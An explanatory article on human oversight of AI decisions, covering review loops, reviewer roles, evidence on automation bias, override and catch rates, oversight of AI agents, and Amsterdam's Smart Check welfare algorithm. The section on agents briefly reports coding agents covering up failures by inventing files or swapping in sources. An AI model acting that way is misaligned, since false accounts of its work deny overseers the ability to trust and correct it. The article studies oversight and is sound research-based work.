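# Overseeing AI decisions with affected communities, empowered reviewers and a right of appeal

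## What a human review loop is and what a fuller system of oversight adds

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is how people check, correct and answer for decisions that an organisation makes with an AI system. Its most common form is the human review loop, in which a person checks or approves the system's output before or after it takes effect. Governments rely on it heavily. In 2022 the researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. *Humans in the Loop*, from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), reports that London councils have begun to name an officer as the "human-in-the-loop" for a given system. A fuller system of oversight keeps this reviewer and also lets the people affected by the decisions influence the choice of AI system, challenge a decision, appeal to someone independent and obtain a remedy. Their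 complaints can also lead to changes in the AI system itself.

Suppose a benefits agency uses AI to decide 100,000 claims a year. It refuses 20,000 of them, and 4,000 of those refusals are wrong. If all 80,000 grants are correct, the agency can truthfully advertise 96% accuracy, even though one in five of the refused claims should have been granted.

### Three places for a reviewer

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) define a human in the loop as an individual who takes part in a particular decision that involves an algorithm. They deliberately do not require that the person be effective, because the laws they survey often put someone into a process without making sure that the person can do the job. Many writers distinguish a human "in" the loop, who takes part in each decision, from a human "on" the loop, who oversees the operation as a whole. Humans are "off" the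 loop when nobody does either. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) adds the term "human-in-command" for people who determine what the AI does at a higher level.

A designer has to choose among three arrangements, which catch different errors. In review before a decision, an officer at the benefits agency checks each proposed refusal and confirms or changes it before the letter goes out. The officer sees all 4,000 wrong refusals, so the result depends on whether the officer notices the errors. In monitoring during operation, someone watches figures for the whole system and can pause it. This suits sudden faults, but if the AI has wrongly refused about 77 people a week since its first week, the line on the chart is flat and the monitor has no reason to investigate. Review on request starts only when a claimant asks. If a tenth of the wrongly refused claimants ask, the reviewer can help at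 most 400 of them, and the other 3,600 refusals are not reviewed.

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, distinguishes two kinds of overseer by whether they could have changed the original output. First-degree overseers could have, such as a doctor who weighs an AI's diagnosis or a content moderator who decides whether a post stays up. Second-degree overseers act afterwards, through reviews, audits and appeals. The two roles need different skills. The doctor has to know medicine, while an auditor of the same system may find statistics more useful.

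The definition also matters legally, because the General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's privacy law, restricts "solely automated" decisions that significantly affect a person. Crootof and colleagues cite Reuben Binns and Michael Veale's criticism that the rule covers only the last step of a decision. Suppose the agency's AI sorts claims into "likely valid" and "suspect", and an officer then refuses most of the suspect ones. The sorting heavily influenced the outcomes, but a person made the final decisions, so the rule may not apply. Laux adds that even nominal human involvement might take a system outside the rule, although European data protection authorities have asked that oversight be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

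Whether a human is in the loop depends on what counts as the loop. Crootof and colleagues use the example of a lift. If the task is only to move the car between floors, no human is in the loop, since lift operators have gone, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is. Similarly, an agency can say that a person makes every decision if it defines the decision as signing the letter.

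### Nine jobs for one person

Lawmakers who call for a human in the loop rarely explain what role that person should play. Crootof and colleagues identified nine possible roles, and one person may hold several at once.

| Role | What the person is there to do | At the invented benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, fit a general rule to an unusual case, counter bias | Find the wrong refusals |
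| Resilience | Act as a backstop when the system breaks down | Stop the letters after a faulty software update |
| Justificatory | Give reasons that make the decision legitimate | Explain the refusal |
| Dignitary | Treat the person as a person | Hear the claimant out |
| Accountability | Carry legal or moral responsibility | Answer for the refusal if it goes to court |
| Stand-in | Serve as proof that somebody did something about the risk | Sign the form |
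| Friction | Slow the system down | Hold each refusal for a day |
| Warm body | Keep a human job in existence | Keep caseworkers in work |
| Interface | Help people to use the system | Type in the claim and read out the result |

Human reviewers need different powers for different roles. A reviewer who is there to correct errors must be able to change the result. One who is there to justify the decision must understand how the machine reached it but need not be able to change it, and one who is there to absorb blame needs no power.

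One officer cannot do all of this well. Finding 4,000 errors among 20,000 refusals means moving quickly through the clear files and spending longer on the doubtful ones, whereas the dignitary role requires the officer to give every claimant a hearing. A manager who wants proof of oversight needs only the officer's signature, and has reason to want it quickly. When a wrong refusal comes to light, the officer who signed it is the easiest person to blame. The researcher M.C. Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the nearest human takes the blame and protects the technology and the people who designed and bought it, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

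People also sometimes defend one role for a human in the loop by citing another. Professionals who fear for their jobs tend to argue that they catch errors, and sometimes they do. But Crootof and colleagues point out that this argument draws attention away from the option of demanding a better algorithm. They want lawmakers to state which role they intend the human to play or, failing that, to require the system's designers to state it.

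There is some evidence that human reviewers correct errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS that flagged people for fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, and began taking money from wages and tax refunds when no reply came. A later audit found that the system was wrong 93% of the time. When a human reviewer had taken part, 44% of the fraud allegations were wrong, though those cases may have differed from the rest. After a class action, the state committed to involving a person in every finding of fraud, but the audit's figures suggest that this step alone could still leave more than four in ten accusations false.

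A visible reviewer helps an operator gain trust and legitimacy even when the reviewer corrects nothing. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI was involved. Laux cites an experiment in which people initially trusted an AI more after hearing that a human was in the loop.

### The people involved

The developer builds the AI system. The operator, often a different organisation, uses it to make or support decisions, and the reviewer checks the system's output on the operator's behalf. The decision subject is the person the operator makes a decision about. An affected community is a wider group whose members bear the system's effects, whether or not they are decision subjects themselves. For the benefits agency, it would include the children of a refused claimant, and people who qualify but never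 apply because they have seen the agency refuse their neighbours.

The EU's AI Act divides the work of oversight between developers and deployers. According to a summary by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc in *Interactive workshop* (2025), the developer of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and the organisation that deploys it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Britain, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify the risks.

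At the AlgoSoc workshop, held in Eindhoven in July 2025, participants from universities, civil society and government played developers, users and decision subjects in two real cases, one from health care and one from welfare. Each group felt powerless and tended to assume that the others knew more and had more control, although all the groups had the same information. Experts playing roles are weak evidence about real developers or claimants, but the exercise suggests how a visible fault can persist when each party leaves it for another to fix.

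### What makes an arrangement a feedback system

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where it was in print by 1958. In a control loop, a device acts, a person or instrument measures the result, and the measurement changes the next action. Many human review loops lack this feedback, so an officer who approves a refusal never learns whether the claimant was entitled to the money.

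Oversight provides feedback when information from the people affected reaches someone who can act on it and the result is reported back to them. Suppose the agency's AI treats a single back payment as monthly income. The claimant sees the mistake at once, but the officer, who has only the file, may not. If the claimant rings a call centre whose staff cannot alter anything, the information doesn't reach anyone who can correct the figure. If the agency corrects the figure but tells nobody, other claimants with the same problem never find out that they have something to challenge. Even when the claimant is told about the correction, the fault remains in the software and can affect the next back payment.

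In *Arguing with AI* (2026), Diakopoulos describes how a challenge to an AI decision would ideally proceed. A person discovers a harmful decision, may ask for an explanation, considers whether to object, and argues for changing it. The system may reply with a justification before a ruling is made. A successful challenge can overturn the decision, bring compensation, change how an organisation governs the system, or lead it to redesign or abandon the system. The first step is often the weak point. People cannot contest AI use they do not know about, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights reported that people are often unaware that AI is being used in a way that affects them.

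### How the idea developed

Doubts about the value of a human hearing after a computer has decided predate today's AI. In 2008 the American law professor Danielle Keats Citron published *Technological Due Process*, a study of automated government decisions. American administrative law had protected people through notice and a hearing for decisions about individuals, and through public consultation for general rules. Citron argued that automated systems both decide individual cases and make rules, without the safeguards for either. Programmers alter the rules as they turn them into code, in ways the public cannot see. Notices tell people too little. Hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right, which is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubt.

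An expert witness could weaken that presumption, but Citron expected American courts to refuse such an expensive step because they weigh the cost of extra procedure against its benefit. The test compares a large fixed cost with the benefit in a single case. If it cost £50,000 to work out why the invented agency's AI goes wrong, no court would order it for one claim. The same work would cost £12.50 per case if it were spread over 4,000 wrong refusals with a common cause. Citron therefore proposed using careful quality control to do part of what hearings no longer could.

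Green concluded in a 2022 survey that reviewers cannot reliably perform the oversight that the policies assign to them, and that such policies may give false reassurance about flawed systems. Green instead proposed institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify an algorithm with evidence and win public approval before using it.

Laux largely agrees, and asks how to build institutions on the assumption that overseers will sometimes be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. In democratic theory, the sociologist Piotr Sztompka had argued that democracies earn trust by building distrust into their structure, through elections, courts and the separation of powers. Laux derives six principles for AI from this argument.

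- Operators justify the system and its oversight.
- Auditors serve for limited periods.
- Groups take decisions that one person might get wrong or be bribed over.
- No overseeing institution holds too much power.
- People can appeal, or go to court, when oversight fails.
- The public can see how oversight works and how well it performs.

These can conflict, since an auditor who rotates out early has less time to learn the system. Laux also sees a problem with Green's demand for evidence. Everyone can agree to count deaths and injuries, but people must agree on what a fair outcome is before anyone can show that reviewers protect fairness. Laux expects the six principles to improve incentives more reliably than competence, though this prediction is based on theory and not on a trial.

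Later writers have broadened the idea of oversight further. Perl, in *Beyond the Human in the Loop*, returns to Citron's starting point and would make transparency, accountability and appeals a matter of constitutional due process. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that good oversight grows out of the relationships that professionals who use an AI have with each other, with its developers and with the people their decisions affect. On this view, a training course cannot permanently supply the skill a reviewer needs. An officer who used to ask a colleague about a strange claim may stop asking when the screen shows a high-confidence score, and the expertise that oversight needs declines.

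Tom Crick, chief scientific adviser at the British government's culture and digital department, sets three tests for human oversight in *Human rights in the loop* (2026), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the parliamentary committee's remark that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not enough. Someone must be able to intervene in the time available (controllability), that person must have real permission to do so (authority), and the person subject to the decision must be able to challenge the outcome and get it changed (contestability). An arrangement that fails any of these tests, Crick argues, can hide the fact that the organisation has handed the decision to the machine. The third test concerns someone outside the organisation, whom older definitions of the loop left out.

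### The parts of a fuller design

These strands combine into a design with eight interdependent parts. For example, an appeal is of little use to a claimant who never received notice.

- Approval before use: the operator presents evidence for the system to people who have the power to say no.
- Participation: affected communities have defined powers over what the system does and how the operator runs it.
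- Reviewer authority: the reviewer has the information, the time and the permission to overrule the AI.
- Notice and challenge: the operator tells decision subjects that it used AI, gives its reasons and explains how to object.
- Independent appeal: someone who had no part in the decision, and who can change it, examines it again.
- Remedy: the operator provides redress, which may mean reversal, restitution, compensation, an apology or a change that prevents a repeat.
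- System correction: the operator searches individual complaints for shared causes and repairs the system, along with the other decisions that the same fault spoiled.
- Measurement: the operator publishes figures such as the catch rate, which is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and the reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that the appeal body overturns.

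## Find out whether human review catches the AI's errors

Before the system goes live, an operator can measure how often reviewers catch the AI's errors by giving them cases whose correct answers are already known. It should compare how well the reviewers decide alone, the AI decides alone, and the two decide together. The operator needs the AI's results alone because reviewers may do better with the AI's help while still replacing many of its correct answers with wrong ones. It needs the reviewers' results alone to tell whether the AI leads them into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

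*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people who did a task with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, usually considered a medium-sized effect. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results varied widely and covered creative work as well as decisions, so they cannot predict how a particular office will do. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand.

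### How to set up the test

The invented benefits agency, where 4,000 of the AI's 20,000 refusals are wrong, could start with 1,000 old claims that the AI would refuse. Experienced officers would first decide the right answer to each claim from the full evidence, without seeing the AI's output. Past decisions are a poor guide to the right answers because some were mistaken. The agency would then assign the claims to its reviewers at random, showing the AI's recommendation for half of them.

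Settling 1,000 claims is slow, but a much smaller test gives an imprecise estimate of the reviewers' catch rate. If reviewers see 100 wrong refusals and correct 60, the true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. If they see ten and correct six, it could be anywhere from about 30% to over 80%.

The test has to include cases the AI gets wrong, since a reviewer who approves everything gets a perfect score when the AI is always right. The agency also needs to count how often reviewers change a correct output, because someone who reverses every refusal will catch all the wrongful ones. Some of the errors should come without a warning from the AI, because a reviewer who has learned to rely on its warnings may miss a problem it failed to flag.

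Reviewers may try harder when they know they are being tested, so an operator can also slip known errors into their ordinary work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call these planted errors canaries and treat a missed one as direct evidence that the reviewer's judgment has declined. They warn that managers could turn such monitoring into workplace surveillance. The benefits agency would have to ensure that no planted refusal reached a real claimant.

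Some decisions have no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring. The developer of a hiring tool may judge its fairness with a statistical measure, but a reviewer who has to protect candidates' rights must apply EU non-discrimination law, where courts rely heavily on context. If the reviewer agrees with the tool's assessment of a candidate, it is hard to tell whether the tool misled them. An employer could still test the factual parts, such as whether reviewers notice when the tool gets a candidate's qualifications wrong.

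### How reviewers respond to wrong output

In several experiments, researchers have deliberately given doctors bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

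| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time. The drop may be a different size in a clinic, where the AI would make fewer errors and a mistake would harm a patient. The effect may also have little to do with AI, since in another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians lost about as much accuracy when they thought the same wrong advice came from a human expert.

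An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, readers found a median of 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and included an unusually large number of errors, but it suggests that testing reviewers only on false alarms would overstate how safe the review is.

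Training did not fully protect doctors either. In a randomised trial, 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course in AI literacy worked through six written cases with a language model. Half of the physicians received suggestions with serious errors in three of the cases, and they reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the course helped.

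*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised experiment reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (*npj Digital Medicine*, November 2026). Forty-eight physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help while the researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Just one physician in eight mentioned the AI's decline unprompted, and a direct question brought the share who reported it to 37.5%.

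The experiment also tested a popular remedy, having people record their own judgment before they see the AI's. It did not improve performance. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, physicians who judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. These figures also show how often physicians caught the AI's errors. The task was artificial, 38% of the participants were still in training, and few real systems fail so suddenly. Earlier studies had found that judging first can help, so an operator considering the method should test it on its own reviewers.

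Some faults are almost impossible to notice when looking at one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez reports that when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor might have noticed that one alert was wrong, but had no way to see how the model performed across the hospital.

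### What oversight policies ask of reviewers

Policymakers have mostly taken the reviewer's ability for granted. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found that policymakers rarely cite evidence that human oversight achieves their goals. Of the 41 policies surveyed, 20 restrict fully automated decisions. Another 14 emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and ten of those concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. The other seven call for "meaningful" human input. None defines the term precisely, but they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

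Green compared these expectations with research on how people use algorithms. Letting people disagree with an algorithm is not enough, because they tend to reject its good advice and accept its bad advice. American judges could already depart from risk scores, and studies in several places found that they often did so to detain defendants the tool had recommended for release. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

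Understanding the algorithm may not help much either. In some of the studies Green cites, explanations made people trust a wrong recommendation more, and in another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at spotting its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues did find larger improvements over people working alone when the AI gave explanations. But they were comparing different experiments, and a better average score does not show that people caught more of the AI's mistakes.

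Reviewers also find it hard to weigh everything independently of the AI. Automation bias persists after training and after explicit instructions to check the machine. In simulated cases, judges, law students and members of the public gave risk more weight relative to other considerations once they had seen a risk score.

Green thinks better design can only partly solve this. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff do, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making predictions themselves. Reviewers do sometimes catch errors. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. But the research supports the view that a policy cannot assume reviewers will do this.

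### What an override rate can show

The override rate is the share of the AI's outputs that reviewers change. It is much easier to collect than a catch rate, because nobody has to know the right answers. European and British guidance treats a very low override rate as a warning. If reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, regulators may regard its decisions as solely automated.

A low reversal rate can also be correct. If 200 of an AI's 20,000 refusals are wrong, a perfect reviewer reverses 1% of them. At the benefits agency, where 4,000 of the 20,000 refusals are wrong, the same 1% would mean reviewers had corrected at most one error in twenty. A high rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching errors either. An officer who reversed a random tenth of the agency's refusals would change 2,000 of them, and about 1,600 of those claimants would not be entitled to the money.

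Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct at three times the true rate, according to research that Green cites. The researchers could tell that the officers trusted the system too much only because they knew which matches were right. An operator that sees a low override rate but doesn't know which of the AI's decisions were right should test its reviewers before it accuses them of rubber-stamping.

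Setting a target for overrides would make matters worse, since reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions. Green objects to relying on frequent overrides at all, arguing that if policymakers trust an algorithm only when people often overrule it, they should improve it or stop using it.

### Evidence that people and AI can work well together

The best evidence for keeping people involved comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI sorted the mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read each low- or intermediate-risk mammogram, and two read each high-risk one.

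Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. Doctors diagnosed interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could easily be chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that screening with AI was no worse. An earlier analysis found that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

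This study was much larger than the experiments with deliberately wrong advice, and it took place in ordinary screening. But it tested the whole arrangement, including how the AI divided the work, and did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show how much the radiologists added or how many of the AI's errors they caught. They may have added less than the headline figures suggest. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, which covers 115,973 cases, an AI by itself found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader. The AI would also have called back more women for further tests, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

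Hospitals can also arrange the work so that the AI can't sway the radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A case with a high enough AI risk score went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than conventional reading. One group of the heart-sound physicians also judged first, but they then saw the AI's answer, which could still sway them.

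### Whether a less accurate reviewer adds errors

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* sets out the argument that a human reviewer just adds noise if an AI is consistently better than people at a task. Some experiments fit this argument. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. The median score was 76% for those who could consult GPT-4 and 74% for those who could not, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4.

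Vaccaro's team found a similar pattern in an earlier analysis of 106 experiments. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), people and AI together did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Most of the experiments used older, simpler AI systems.

But average accuracy does not show whether review reduces errors at a particular office. When a decision has only two possible outcomes, every override either fixes an error or creates one, so review reduces errors if more than half of the overrides are right. Suppose reviewers at the benefits agency reverse half of the wrong refusals and 5% of the correct ones. The table shows the results with the present AI and with a better one.

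| Out of 20,000 refusals | Present AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 4,000 | 400 |
| Errors the reviewers fix | 2,000 | 200 |
| Errors the reviewers create | 800 | 980 |
| Wrong after review | 2,800 | 1,180 |

The same reviewers remove 1,200 errors from the present AI's outputs but add 780 to the better AI's. In general, review reduces errors when *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, *c* is the catch rate, and *f* is the share of correct outputs that reviewers mistakenly change. With these figures, review helps when more than about 9% of the AI's refusals are wrong.

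Whether the argument is right depends on when the reviewer steps in. Suppose an officer would decide most claims less accurately than the AI, but overrules it only when a bank statement contradicts the income it used. If the officer does this 300 times and is right in 250, the review corrects 250 errors and introduces 50, leaving 200 fewer errors.

The agency may also care more about some errors than others. If it considers a wrong refusal three times as bad as a wrong payment, review is worthwhile when more than a quarter of the overrides are right. The reviewers in the table would still do more harm than good with the better AI, since only 17% of their overrides are right.

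When reviewers make a strong AI's decisions worse, the operator can take them off routine cases. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Price to test medical AI with minimal oversight from clinicians, then have experts audit random samples of cases once it is in use. This would free overworked clinicians and could bring care to more people. But auditing one case in a hundred doesn't directly help patients in the other ninety-nine, so this approach suits systems whose remaining errors are rare or mild.

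### When a simple loop is enough

A simple human review loop works best when the reviewer can check the output against something other than the AI's own account of it. Sánchez suggests this may explain why AI has helped in some medical tasks and not others, though no trial has tested the idea directly. In a trial with 685 patients, software that marked possible growths during a colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found one from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctor could look at the marked spot and decide whether it was a growth. By contrast, checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one.

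The reviewer also needs time to make the check, and the operator must be able to undo a mistake before it does serious harm. For example, the benefits agency might use AI to copy the monthly pay from a payslip into a form. An officer can compare the two numbers in a few seconds, and if the officer misses an error, the agency can correct the next payment. Simple human review is probably enough there, provided that a test shows officers notice wrong numbers. But if the AI predicts which claimants will commit fraud, the officer has nothing to compare the prediction with, and a family that loses its income may fall behind on rent before anyone corrects the mistake.

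Even if officers correct 90% of the agency's wrong refusals, 400 people a year will still lose money they should have had, so the agency would also need an appeal. Reviewers may also catch fewer errors as they get used to the AI. At four Polish endoscopy centres, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found growths fell from 28.4% before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over those months could explain the drop, but it is a reason to repeat the test after launch.

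### Why AI agents are harder to review

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, choosing its own actions and using other software, so the person overseeing it has to follow far more than a single recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this person is often also the user, who wants the job done and keeps being asked to approve the next step. After enough requests, people stop reading them closely, which is known as approval fatigue.

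Reviewers then look for shortcuts. Experienced programmers who supervised coding agents assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, or that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Researchers have also found agents that covered up failures by inventing files or swapping in other sources, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's final summary may find nothing wrong.

Mitchell and colleagues also worry that if tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, developers who train agents on those approvals may reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. They answer the objection that users will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They base their argument on earlier research on automation and do not measure how many of an agent's errors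 reviewers catch.

People cannot realistically approve every step an AI agent takes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. Operators can relax these requirements as an agent proves reliable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cautions that an emergency stop or a rollback may not work when an agent acts very quickly or does something irreversible. Close oversight can also be so burdensome that it defeats the purpose of using an agent.

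A test for agents should include errors in the middle of a task. At the benefits agency, an agent might write a clear refusal letter after looking up the wrong person's bank record. The test would show whether officers open the record or just read the letter. The agency could also delete a file and then ask the agent to summarise it, to see whether the agent reports that it cannot. If the agent only drafts letters, officers could check them in a batch at the end of the day, but if it can stop payments, an officer should approve each stop before it happens.

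## Involve affected people before the system is chosen

A reviewer can correct a wrong decision but has no say in whether the organisation should use AI for that kind of decision. Green points out that even perfect reviewers could not repair a system whose purpose is unjust, and that their presence would make the system harder to oppose. The people who will live with the system can ask whether it should be used at all, and they have the most influence before the operator has spent money on it. Whoever involves them has to settle who takes part, when they join, what they may decide and what support they get. Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare algorithm shows how much these choices matter.

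### Smart Check, a welfare algorithm that claimants opposed

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city set out in 2019 to replace the caseworker's initial review with an algorithm called Smart Check. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of investigations, and save €2.4 million a year.

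The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government had resigned in 2021 after authorities using an algorithm to look for fraud wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of cheating the childcare benefits system. Amsterdam chose a model whose predictions people can trace, trained it on 3,400 past investigations, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

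Amsterdam's Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefits recipients, advocates and other representatives, advised the city on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check, a system for flagging possible fraud in welfare applications, to the council in autumn 2021 and met with it twice more. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council objected in March 2022 that treating age as a sign of possible fraud was discriminatory. It also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing so much personal data, and that the city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control. It advised the city to stop. The developers removed age and other variables that might discriminate but continued the project, and the council ended its involvement.

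Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that, in the first tests, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag a non-Dutch applicant than a Dutch one. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The city reweighted past cases by the applicant's nationality and retrained the model, and most of the gap disappeared. It also found that its caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often.

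In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with Smart Check now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Investigations increased, but the share that found a problem barely changed. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city set the score threshold for triggering an investigation too low. More than half the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced investigations, but the low threshold does not explain the new bias.

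Accounts of the pilot contradict each other. Openresearch.amsterdam reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produce fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports gives a less favourable account, which is probably more reliable because it is based on counts that the city produced from the pilot data. Lighthouse Reports also says the model replaced manual screening during the pilot, whereas the Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing the same applications. If no one reviewed the same applications, the city could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results.

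In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, recommended ending the project. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended it because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The elected city council agreed the following April. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The city then returned to manual screening, which its own analysis had found to be biased.

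The decision came 20 months after the Participation Council had asked for it. A veto would have saved the later spending and spared the people the pilot wrongly flagged. It might also have prevented the city from learning about its caseworkers' bias, which it measured while developing the model. But the city could have tested its caseworkers without building an algorithm, and Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the council had always called the existing process discriminatory.

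### When to bring people in

By the time the Participation Council saw Smart Check, the team had chosen the data and parameters and analysed the model for bias. Council members could object to a variable, but the city had already decided which problem to solve. Van der Vliet and other advocates thought it was the wrong one. They were more worried about living costs rising faster than benefits, and about having to document every change that might affect a claim. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

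An operator can act on such suggestions if it asks for them before writing a specification. The invented benefits agency might first ask claimants where its current process goes wrong. If they say staff misread back payments, a clearer form might solve the problem more cheaply than AI. Before signing a contract, the agency could show claimants the systems on offer and include the option of buying none. Before launch, it could show them the test results, including how many errors its reviewers had caught.

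*Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) recommends this kind of continuing involvement to American benefits agencies. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates fighting benefit cuts made with technology, published the report after a workshop that included officials and benefits recipients. It advises agencies to consider first whether an algorithm suits the task, and not to use one if it doesn't. If an agency goes ahead, the people likely to be affected, particularly current recipients, should have meaningful input into the algorithm's adoption, design, use and oversight. The report also recommends regular points for reflection and outreach, because agencies can easily overlook the early design stage and the period well after launch.

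### Who takes part

An operator that picks the participants can pick agreeable ones. Drawing lots prevents this and can reach people who would never volunteer, but the result depends on whose names go into the draw. If claimants make up 5% of adults, a panel of 24 drawn from all adults would contain about one claimant on average and would have a 29% chance of containing none. The benefits agency should draw from its own records instead, and reserve places for people it has refused and for small groups such as claimants who need an interpreter. Its records will still miss people who qualify but never applied.

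Community organisations can bring experience that a randomly chosen claimant may lack. Van der Vliet helped found the group Women on Welfare in the late 1970s and kept a stack of papers on Smart Check. Someone with that background may recognise an old problem in a new system, and the organisation can keep up the pressure after the panel has finished. But its leaders may not share the views of everyone they speak for. Paul de Koning, who managed the Smart Check pilot, thought the Participation Council would never have approved the project, whatever the city did. An operator that suspects its opponents can't be persuaded should still answer their objections, because they may be right.

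An open call is cheap and can reach people who are not on any list. It favours people with free time, confidence and strong opinions, and the companies selling the system can respond too. If 300 people reply to the benefits agency and 240 object, the agency has learned what the objections are, but not what share of claimants hold them. Open calls are therefore better for gathering evidence than for taking votes.

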